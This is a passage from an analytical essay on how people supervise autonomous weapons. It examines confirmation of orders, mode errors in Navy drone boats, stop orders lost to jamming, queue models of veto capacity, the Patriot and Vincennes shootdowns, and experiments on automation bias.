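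Soldiers have similar rules about wording. On an artillery radio net, "repeat" is an order to fire again, so anyone who has misheard a message says "say again". A newcomer might well say "repeat" when he only wants to hear the message again. Software would have to infer which meaning he intended unless speakers kept to the restricted vocabulary.

Reading the order back helps, but it confirms only that the words arrived. If the drone repeats "clear the wood", the commander still can't tell how it will treat the ambulance. It would be more useful for the drone to state its interpretation, such as "attack any vehicle inside this boundary, including on the track, until noon". Language models are good at producing such summaries, and this may be their most valuable contribution. But the summary has to come from the instructions the drone will execute. If the model only paraphrases what the commander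 said, the paraphrase can be accurate while the instructions are wrong.

At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a 20-word order takes eight seconds, the readback takes another eight, and the operator needs about a second more to say "correct". That delay hardly matters for a two-hour search, but it makes voice useless for redirecting a drone that is twelve seconds from impact. An operator with ten drones would spend well over a minute just listening to one readback from each. A map on a screen is quicker to check than speech, but the operator has to be looking at it. Restricted vocabularies also require training time, which the contest is partly meant to save.

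An army could avoid some of the drawbacks of confirmation by requiring it for orders that start or widen an attack and letting stop orders take effect at once, because mistakenly attacking is much worse than mistakenly stopping.

### The wrong mode

A correct command can have the wrong effect if the weapon is in a different mode from the one the operator has in mind. Suppose one operator switches a drone from "observe" to "attack" and hands over to a colleague without mentioning the change. The colleague then sends the drone to look at a farmhouse. The drone correctly receives the command he meant to send, but because it is in attack mode, it attacks the first thing there that matches its target profile.

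Something like this happened, without weapons, at Channel Islands Harbor in California on 23 June 2025. The fullest account is a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). Small vessels were towing the US Navy's self-driving boats out to sea for a test, with their engines in neutral and their autonomy mode off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one of the self-driving boats a message that disabled the lock on that mode, and the mode came on.

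In autonomy mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, including the vessel towing it. The boat surged forward, still on its tow rope, and swerved from side to side until it capsized the towboat and threw the captain into the water. Then it turned and came back towards him at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered his vessel into its path, and a third boat pulled the man out. The incident lasted about three minutes and left him with no serious injuries.

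Like the area drawn around the wood, the 80-metre rule was sensible but lacked an exception, and it may explain some of the swerving. The captain thought the boat he was towing was inert, and when it turned out not to be, he had no way to take control of it. Afterwards, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

A Navy spokesperson said that the boat had "received an inadvertent command" that turned on its engine, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. A source told Reuters that software failures had combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and another company's autonomy software. The Reuters report, carried in Dawn's *The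 US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), gives the same explanation for a collision in July, when one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. The accounts of the June accident are compatible if a slip of the finger started it and badly connected software failed to contain it, in which case blaming only the operator on the dock would overlook the software's part.

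### Stop orders that fail

A supervisor has a stop button, but her order must pass through a console, a radio link, a receiver and a check that it is genuine before it reaches the software that steers the weapon. A delay at any step leaves her less time to veto the attack, and a failure at any step prevents the order from taking effect.

A small drone's radio link is also more likely to fail in the last seconds before impact, when failure is most dangerous. As the drone dives at its target, it drops behind trees and buildings that block the signal. An enemy may be jamming the link as well.

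Sending the order several times helps if the losses are independent. If each message has a 30 per cent chance of being lost, the chance of losing five in a row is about 0.2 per cent. But a hill or a jammer that blocks the first message will probably block the other four, so the chance of losing all five could be close to 30 per cent.

If the weapon accepts any stop order, the enemy will soon learn to send fake ones. The weapon can guard against this by requiring cryptographic proof that an order is genuine, but it may then reject a real order that interference has damaged. The supervisor cannot tell whether an order was rejected or lost unless the weapon sends back a receipt, which may also be lost because it travels over the same unreliable link.

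Engineers also have to decide what a weapon does when it cannot use the commands it receives. In a test in May 2025, for example, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when the boats "rejected their inputs" and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. The boats ran Lattice, autonomy software from the company Anduril. Crews worked through the night and were still towing boats to shore until nine the next morning. The Navy said that it had handled the exercise safely, though four sailors added unusual warnings to a routine follow-up report. Anduril responded to the coverage with a blog post that said "We do fail … a lot".

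Idling is a much better response to unusable commands than carrying on, but the drifting boats were still a potential hazard to the other vessels. A flying drone has no equivalent of idling. It can circle until its battery runs down, fly home, or come down somewhere with its explosives on board, and the safest choice depends on what is below it.

These faults would matter more on an armed boat, where an accidental command could do much more damage than capsizing a towboat. Manson reports that during the 2025 tests, the people behind the programme were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned vessel. In 2026, according to Sandboxx, the Navy used the same model of boat, running Lattice, as an armed one-way attack drone against a retired warship in the RIMPAC exercise. The Navy may well have fixed the earlier problems by then.

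### Silence as permission

With a human on the loop, the weapon treats silence as permission. A chairman does the same when he asks for objections, waits a moment and declares the motion carried, but he can see that the members are present, awake and able to hear him. The weapon detects only that no message has arrived, which could mean that the operator approves, is absent or asleep, or never received the alert.

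| Why no veto arrives | What the supervisor wants | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| She has looked and agrees | The attack | A button to approve it |
| She is still deciding | More time | A button to postpone it |
| She is busy with another drone | She has formed no view | A prompt that she has to answer |
| She is wounded or has left her post | She has formed no view | A regular check that she has to answer |
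| Her display has frozen | She does not know about the attack | An automatic signal that the display is working |
| Jamming has blocked her veto | No attack | Loss of a regular signal on the link |

In the last case the supervisor was not silent at all. She vetoed the attack, and only the weapon's receiver was silent.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this ambiguity can matter. A weapon announces 1,000 attacks, 50 of them on people or objects it ought to spare. The supervisor is watching, with a working link, 80 per cent of the time, and the example assumes, very generously, that she vetoes every wrong attack she sees. She stops 40 of the 50. The weapon receives no veto in the other 960 cases and attacks each time. She looked and agreed in 760 of those cases. Nobody was effectively watching in the other 200, which include the ten remaining wrong attacks.

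With a human in the loop, the same supervisor would approve the 760 attacks and the weapon would not carry out the 200. This would prevent ten wrong attacks, but also 190 lawful ones. An army that cares mainly about the 190 has a reason to prefer a veto, particularly if the targets are incoming missiles. The figure of 80 per cent is also unlikely to stay constant. It will fall when many attacks come at once, which is when armies most want to treat silence as approval.

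Engineers can remove part of the ambiguity. The console can send a regular signal, say once a second, and the weapon can treat the link as cut if three in a row fail to arrive. For about three seconds, though, a veto could be lost while the link still seemed to be working. To detect an injured or absent supervisor, engineers could adapt a system used on many trains, which brake automatically if the driver does not respond to a regular check. But drivers can learn to respond without thinking about the track, and a supervisor could likewise respond without looking at the target.

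None of these devices distinguishes a supervisor who agrees with an attack from one who is distracted. To do that, the weapon would have to request her decision on each attack and wait for it, which would put her in the loop.

Defenders of supervision on the loop can argue that the justification for each attack comes from the operator's decision to launch the weapon in a particular place against a particular type of target. On this view, the supervisor's silence means only that nothing has happened to change that decision. This is convincing for a ship under missile attack, because the crew had that situation in mind when they switched the system on. But if the launch decision justifies each attack, the supervisor's silence adds nothing to the justification, and an army cannot also count it as a second check on the target.

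## Which errors can a supervisor see and stop in time?

A supervisor can veto a wrong attack only if she can see the error on her console, has time to judge it before the veto window closes, has the authority to stop the attack, and can get her order through to the weapon. If any of these conditions fails, the attack goes ahead, because the weapon attacks unless it receives a veto. If each condition held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about a third of wrong attacks would still go ahead.

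*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), written for a Washington think tank, treats the time between a failure and its correction as a key part of the risk. A supervisor can in principle halt the weapon, but messages take time to travel, and she needs time to realise that something is wrong and work out what to do. Scharre compares this with a self-driving car, in which a steering wheel is useful to an attentive person at low speed but gives "merely the illusion of control" in dense traffic at motorway speed, particularly if the person isn't paying attention.

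A supervisor's authority to stop an attack is easy to overlook because it depends on the army's rules rather than on the equipment. A corporal may have a working stop button but standing orders to ask the captain before pressing it. In a simulation described in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), people supervising four armed drones had to request permission to postpone an attack. The answer always took five seconds, and a request made just before the deadline had no chance of approval. If an army applied the same rule to a veto with a 20-second window, waiting for permission would take up a quarter of the window.

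### Sorting the errors

The table assumes that the supervisor has full authority and is watching live video from the weapon's own camera.

| Error | Can she see it? | Can she stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon takes a baker's van for an army truck, in clear video | Yes | Usually |
| It selects a target outside its permitted area | Yes, if the console shows a map | Usually |
| It takes a hoe for a rifle from 100 metres | Probably not without a closer view | Rarely |
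| It overlooks a child beside the target | Only if she searches the whole picture | Sometimes |
| It attacks a bus that has just dropped off its soldiers | Not unless somebody tells her | Rarely |
| It attacks a man who is surrendering outside the frame | No | No |
| It attacks a tank crew who open their hatches during its dive | Yes, for a few seconds | Rarely |
| It attacks a man who raises his hands after the link is lost | No | No |
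| It attacks without sending an alert | Not beforehand | Not the first time |

Vetoes work best against mistakes about objects. A baker's van will look the same twenty seconds later, so the supervisor can check it at any point in the veto window and reach the same answer. Mistakes about surrender are much harder to stop, because people often surrender in response to the attack itself. A soldier may not know the drone is there until he hears it dive, and by then much of the veto window has passed.

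A quick supervisor can also miss a late surrender. If she correctly decides within ten seconds that a man is an armed fighter and turns to the next drone, she won't see if he then drops his rifle. To see that, she would have to watch each attack to the end, which would take 20 seconds instead of ten.

Better video would not help with the bus. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, argue that a user must understand the context in which a weapon operates as well as what triggers its attacks. They think older air defence guns raised fewer concerns partly because the guns stay in one place and their users are beside them. Someone standing next to a gun can notice changes in the surroundings that its sensors miss. A drone's supervisor may see the road only through the drone's camera, and so be unable to learn that the soldiers got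 off the bus at the last village.

The table leaves out cases where the weapon wrongly holds fire. If it mistakes an active fighter for one who is surrendering, it issues no attack alert, so the supervisor has nothing to veto. This matters less for protecting people, but it means she can't work out the weapon's full error rate from her record of alerts.

### Labels or video

What the supervisor can see also depends on how much the software processes the picture first. Suppose the weapon has misread a baker's van, and her console shows it as a red icon on a map, labelled "military truck, 0.91". She can check whether the icon is inside the permitted area and whether friendly troops are nearby, but not whether the object is a military truck. The confidence score doesn't help much, since it comes from the same software.

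If the console shows raw video instead, she has independent evidence, but she must repeat the weapon's work by finding the vehicle, identifying it, looking for people around it and judging what they are doing. She sees the scene from the same distance and angle as the weapon, so a 12-pixel pedestrian is no clearer to her.

Displays for large groups of robots tend to show labels. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes American field exercises in which the human commander wore a virtual reality headset and saw the battlefield as a three-dimensional model. Printed tags around the training site stood for civilians, enemies and explosives. When a robot's camera read a tag, software added the matching icon to the model. The commander had no direct view of the site. This was a reasonable way to study the control of a swarm,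 and it kept the display manageable. But if the software had marked a civilian as an enemy, the commander could not have detected the mistake from the icon.

A compromise is to send the supervisor a short clip with the weapon's label drawn on it. The designer must then choose how much of the scene to show. A tight crop around a truck shows it most clearly but may cut out the man beside it with his hands up.

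### A model of one supervisor

A simple queue model with invented numbers shows how the time limit works. Alerts about intended attacks reach one supervisor at random times, and she handles them in turn. Each review takes her 10 seconds on average, but it can take much less or much more. She has 20 seconds from the moment an alert appears to veto the attack.

Alerts arrive at an average rate of λ per minute, the supervisor could review μ per minute if she never had to wait for one, and the veto window lasts W minutes. Here μ is 6 and W is ⅓. Once a queue of this type has settled down, the share of reviews she finishes too late is e^(−(μ−λ)W), where μ−λ is her spare capacity. At three alerts a minute, that share is e^(−(6 − 3) × ⅓) = e^(−1), or about 0.37.

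In the last column of the table, we also assume that the stop order gets through 90 per cent of the time and that the supervisor spots half of the errors she reviews.

| Alerts per minute | Time she is busy | Reviews finished too late | Wrong attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 19% | 37% |
| 3 | 50% | 37% | 28% |
| 5 | 83% | 72% | 13% |

At three alerts a minute, she finishes 63 per cent of reviews in time and stops about 28 per cent of the wrong attacks (0.63 × 0.9 × 0.5). Yet she is idle half the time, so an inspector might well conclude that she could handle more drones and assign them to her.

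The formula depends heavily on how much review times vary. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) models remote supervisors of self-driving cars as a similar queue, and acknowledges that its exponential distribution of service times can be unrealistic because a task rarely takes no time at all. If every review took exactly ten seconds, the share finished too late would fall to 2, 18 and 62 per cent. The result for a busy supervisor therefore changes fairly little, while the 19 per cent for a quiet post comes mostly from occasional long reviews.

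Alerts will probably cluster more than random arrival would predict, because drones searching the same road will find the same convoy at the same time. If ten alerts arrive together and each review takes exactly ten seconds, the supervisor can finish two before the window closes, and the other eight attacks go ahead. Averaged over ten minutes, this is only one alert a minute, so the average would not show the overload.

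The calculation also treats lateness, link failures and overlooked errors as independent, but they probably aren't. Heavy fighting brings more alerts and more jamming at once, and a hurried supervisor will spot fewer errors. On the other hand, the model assumes she works through alerts that have already expired. A console that removed them would let her spend that time on attacks she could still stop. The model also assumes she has full authority, and it doesn't count lawful attacks she vetoes by mistake.

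At three alerts a minute, the supervisor would stop 28 per cent of wrong attacks. Of three possible improvements, each made alone, a perfect radio link would help least, raising that share to 32 per cent. Doubling the veto window to 40 seconds would raise it to 39 per cent, and spotting every error she reviewed would raise it to 57 per cent.

The model also allows a rough comparison of labels and video. Suppose that showing only labels cuts the average review to two seconds, but the supervisor then spots just 5 per cent of errors, such as targets on the wrong side of a boundary. At five alerts a minute, she finishes nearly every review in time and stops about 4.5 per cent of wrong attacks. With video, she is late for 72 per cent of reviews but stops 13 per cent of wrong attacks. Labels would therefore look better in a trial that measured only how promptly supervisors responded, even though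 video allows her to stop more wrong attacks.

A supervisor may be more useful than these percentages imply, because she can learn from an attack she failed to stop. Scharre points out that a person on the loop may notice a failure only after it has happened but can still limit the damage. If a fleet keeps mistaking a certain grey coat for a uniform, she could ground every drone once she catches one making the mistake. If she has a 28 per cent chance of stopping each wrong attack, two or three would succeed on average before her first veto, and at 13 per cent about seven would. These figures again assume that the chances are independent, but if the coat looks like a uniform to her as well, she may never catch the mistake.

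### How many drones can one person supervise?

Researchers have studied a related limit for decades called "fan-out", the number of robots one person can manage. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) explains that it depends on how long a robot can be left alone (neglect time) compared with how long a person needs to attend to it (interaction time). The usual formula divides neglect time by interaction time and adds one. If a drone can fly by itself for 50 seconds and then needs ten seconds of attention, one person can manage six drones.

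Cummings and Mitchell argued that this formula is too optimistic because it leaves out waiting. A drone may wait while the operator deals with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs attention. They added these delays to the interaction time. With 15 seconds of waiting, the same operator can manage only three drones (50 divided by 25, plus one).

In a test of the idea, 12 people, nine of them officer cadets or serving officers, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The test compared four displays, with three people using each. The most automated display put its users on the loop, meaning the computer armed and fired the weapons unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds.

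Across all the displays, operators took an average of 82 seconds to deal with a problem, and drones waited an average of 35 seconds for their turn. When operators failed to notice that a drone needed attention, the delay averaged 264 seconds. Including these delays reduced the predicted number of drones per person by 36 per cent with the veto display and by up to 67 per cent with the others. Even the 36 per cent reduction, the smallest, would lower a prediction of ten drones to about six.

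These figures shouldn't be put straight into the queue model. Participants mostly replanned routes rather than judging targets, the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, and only three people used each display. But the model assumes that the supervisor turns to each alert as soon as she is free, and the long unnoticed delays show that this is optimistic. One of the other displays highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but it made things worse because its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones.

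Adams and colleagues were much more optimistic, answering the question in their title with "Yes!" In the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one person at a time commanded the swarm. Software estimated the commanders' workload from wearable sensors and a model of visual demands, and classified 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, emphasizes that workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. Both descriptions are accurate, because workload crossed the threshold often but did not stay above it for long.

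The study tested only two commanders, who had both helped to build the system and used it for several hours a week. They could give a task to a whole group and let software choose the robots. The design assumed reliable data links with little delay, although individual robots dropped out of contact. The exercise is good evidence that a trained person can direct a hundred robots through a mission, but it didn't measure whether that person could notice that one of them was about to attack a civilian.

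Other tests found limits with smaller groups of drones. In *FleetScape* (2026), six experienced pilots used a mixed-reality display to manage up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The display helped them keep track of the fleet, but only up to a certain fleet size. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of between four and 24 drones. One drone vanished partway through, and viewers had to report its colour. Adding two or four drones between clips made little clear difference to accuracy, but viewers were less accurate when eight were added than when the number stayed the same. A supervisor who suddenly takes over a wounded colleague's drones might have the same trouble, although spotting a missing dot is a very different task from judging a target.

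Hunt and colleagues conclude from earlier research that no universal limit on the number of drones is practical, because the limit varies with the task, the interface and the behaviour of the swarm. For vetoes, the time available for each decision is probably a better measure than the number of drones. A supervisor has plenty of time for each decision if a hundred drones together propose one attack an hour, but not if five drones reach their targets in the same half minute.

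### Supervision under jamming

Radio jamming drowns out a signal at the receiver. The drone receives the stop order, often close to the enemy's jammer, while the supervisor receives the video farther back. She may therefore clearly see a man raising his hands but be unable to call off the attack. In other places the video fails first, so she could still send a stop order but wouldn't see a reason to.

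Jamming can also shorten the veto window. If the link fails ten seconds before impact and the drone carries on, a 20-second window shrinks to ten. At three alerts a minute, the share of reviews finished too late rises from 37 to 61 per cent. A better display or a more alert supervisor can't recover those last ten seconds, which are also when a soldier is most likely to have noticed the drone.

Drones that can steer themselves to a target are already in use in Ukraine. According to Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* ("Jamming is forcing the emergence of AI drones in Ukraine", 2026), pilots still flew them by hand, but neural networks recognised objects and steered the last stretch to the target. In August 2026 the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal reported, citing an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment, that drones can complete their attack after jamming has cut the operator's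 link. Even if a pilot chose the target, nobody can respond to what the target does once the link is lost. The drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia reportedly had no antenna, so a supervisor would have had no veto window at all.

According to *GURU*, a programme called CODE, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, had one commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials with communications offline. Aircraft that can keep working together without a link are useful, but the commander cannot supervise them while the link is down.

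A shortage of people, like jamming, tends to reduce human supervision. Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, assigns a single pilot to a raid by five bomber drones to save manpower. If all five reached their targets together and each needed ten seconds of checking within a 20-second window, the pilot could check only two. Spacing the arrivals at least ten seconds apart would give the pilot time to check all five, but it would also give the enemy more warning.

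A system for cargo drones already works somewhat like this. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes drones that take off one after another and fly to their destination without satellite navigation. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that avoid collisions. The operator can switch between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the last minutes. This saves the operator's attention for the part of the flight where it matters most. The ministry says the system helped one battalion double its deliveries within a month. However, mistakes in delivering food are far less serious than mistakes in dropping bombs, and the system relies on communications that survive jamming.

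Ukraine's National Guard keeps operators connected despite jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these now make up 70 per cent of the drones the Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable carries both the video and the commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. A supervisor can watch a man until the last moment and still send a stop order, unless the cable snaps. The cable doesn't give her more time to decide, and it limits how far the drone can fly.

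## Do supervisors overrule a weapon when it is wrong?

In the last section's model, a supervisor spots half of the errors she reviews, but that figure is invented. Real evidence comes from air defence, where since the 1980s crews have supervised weapons that can fire by themselves, and from experiments in which people receive wrong advice from a machine.

### Two Patriot accidents

The American Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft from the ground. Its crew is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US units fired at 11 targets in that war. Nine were ballistic missiles, and the other two, or 18 per cent, were the friendly aircraft.

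The first happened at 2.48 a.m. in Kuwait, when it was still 22 March in Britain. A Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base, and a Patriot crew nearby was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Tornado's flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew saw a symbol on their screen that meant such a missile was coming straight at them. The system sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

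A minute is three times the veto window in the last section's example, so shortage of time is only part of the explanation. The Patriot crew also had very little evidence against the symbol. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its aircrew did not know about. The Patriot could have used a second set of identification codes, but nobody had loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and no wide view of the air traffic.

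The Patriot computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The crew's training also covered generic threats, without focusing on those specific to Iraq or on identifying false alarms, and it taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

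Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that this let the system stay in automatic mode but gave people a second look before it could fire. This safeguard failed on 2 April, after radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters only wanted to prepare when he gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." But he had forgotten or never knew that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

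NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* gives a slightly different account, based on a summary of the official investigation. It reports that two batteries mistook the jet itself for a missile and that soldiers violated standard procedures, but Hawley says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

People often cite both accidents as examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. The Tornado accident fits only partly, because most of the contrary evidence never reached the missile crew. According to the British account, the crew launched the missile themselves, so they probably also failed by approving an attack rather than by not vetoing one. The second accident seems more like the one at Channel Islands Harbor, where a boat carried out a command that its operator had not meant to send. Under the standby rule, a routine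 order to get ready also gave permission to fire, and the man who gave the order did not realise this.

After the second accident, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units did not fire again during the war. They also faced no more ballistic missiles, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done in an attack.

### How the Army came to trust the system

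John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led a study of the human causes of the accidents. He traces the accidents to decisions the Army made long before the war.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to stop the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where there are many more aircraft and tracks are easier to misidentify. The Army fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should not use the automatic mode. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles. By 2002, automatic engagement was the default in Army guidance, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024).

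The Army's own tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Developers did not fully fix the problem and operator training did not cover it, so crews were supervising the weapon without knowing which mistakes to look for. The Army also cut training and put less experienced people at the controls. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and crews who did well in them believed they were ready for combat. The Army's inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

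Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the rules on human control. He is well informed but not neutral, since he had warned the Army about these problems in a 1992 paper. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions. It found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks, and that operators had learned to trust the software.

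Neither Hawley nor the board reports how many false tracks crews correctly rejected. With 41,000 coalition sorties and some 60 Patriot units, crews may have rejected many. The 18 per cent is a share of the attacks that went ahead, so it cannot show how often crews failed to stop a mistaken attack.

### The Navy's practice and Iran Air 655

The US Navy defends its ships with Aegis, which has much the same modes as the Army's Patriot. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that the two services use these systems very differently. The Army's rules and training favoured relying on the machine, whereas the Navy's favour the sailors' judgement. Several qualified sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that the identification equipment may be malfunctioning.

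Letting supervisors overrule a weapon is not a complete remedy for what went wrong with Patriot, because supervisors can be wrong when the system is right. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. The crew were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

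The Navy's practice gave sailors the authority and the habit of deciding for themselves, which protects people on an aircraft only if the sailors judge better than the machine. A crew under attack who expect an enemy jet may think they see one even when the display shows an airliner. Telling the crew to be more sceptical of Aegis would not have helped, because its information was correct. If Aegis had controlled the firing and the crew could only have vetoed it, the airliner might have survived, although that depends on the firing criteria the crew had set.

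The 1991 manual also requires sailors to "assume that the contact is an enemy" if time is short and an aircraft does not give the correct reply. So a practice that favours human judgement can still favour attacking when people are in doubt. But the manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of how the Vincennes crew had trained.

Navy ships still shoot down the wrong aircraft. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg hit an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). The shootdown alone does not show whether the sailors followed their equipment or overruled it, so it adds little to the comparison with the Army.

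### Experiments with wrong advice

Accidents involve many causes at once. An experiment can isolate one of them by giving people advice that the researchers know to be wrong.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments framed as drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images of places for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong. Its advice was random and disagreed with them half the time.

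| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| Correct before the robot spoke | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Random guessing would have been right half the time. The robot's physical presence and appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, people deferred as much to a robot on a screen as to one in the room. In the second, people changed their answers in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box, compared with 67.9 per cent for a talking humanoid. People would therefore probably still defer to advice shown as an icon on a military console.

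Changing an answer was sometimes reasonable, though. Participants were unsure of their memories, and nobody told them after each round who had been right, so they had no easy way to discover that the robot was guessing. In the first experiment, those who changed their answers had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept them. The results are good evidence that unsure people defer to a machine they believe is competent, but weaker evidence that people would ignore something they could plainly see.

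In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at ten aircraft for seven or ten seconds each and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, sometimes wrong, that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst. They changed their answer after 23 per cent of the suggestions.

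People with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to switch their answers when given AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include changes from wrong to right. Participants had scored an average of 2.65 out of 5 during practice, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answers.

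*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the study with participants closest to a military crew, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When AI advice was wrong in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to work out the right answer, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, whether an AI or a person, was thoroughly tested as when told it was still in training.

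This is encouraging, but it does not establish that military training made the difference. The cadets started out much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. The gap between the groups remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. But the civilians had taken the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and West Point selects its students. The researchers say that they cannot prove the cause.

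In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with either a robot or a human adviser for three months in a command-post simulation. They then chose how to balance soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Of these 30 cadets, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians instead.

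Cadets seem to have deferred to advice whether or not it came from a machine. But every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their minds only because the researchers asked them again. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so the cadets' responses are weak evidence of whether they would notice a weapon's mistake.

### Bias, attention and skill

Suppose again that a drone has mistaken a baker's van for an army truck. A supervisor with automation bias looks at the van, sees the label "military truck" and believes it. A supervisor whose attention has lapsed doesn't look properly. One who has lost the skill of recognising vehicles may look carefully and doubt the label but be unable to tell whether it is wrong. The drone hits the van in all three cases, but a warning about trusting machines would help only in the first.

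The experiments above mostly concern bias. They lasted minutes and asked for a decision in every round, so nobody had to stay alert through a long quiet watch. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned Hawley's study, described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant for long when nothing unusual is happening. Laboratory research supports him. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial and reporting its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

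A more reliable weapon makes this worse, because its supervisor gets less practice at finding errors and comes to expect that there won't be any. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues in the West Point study, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

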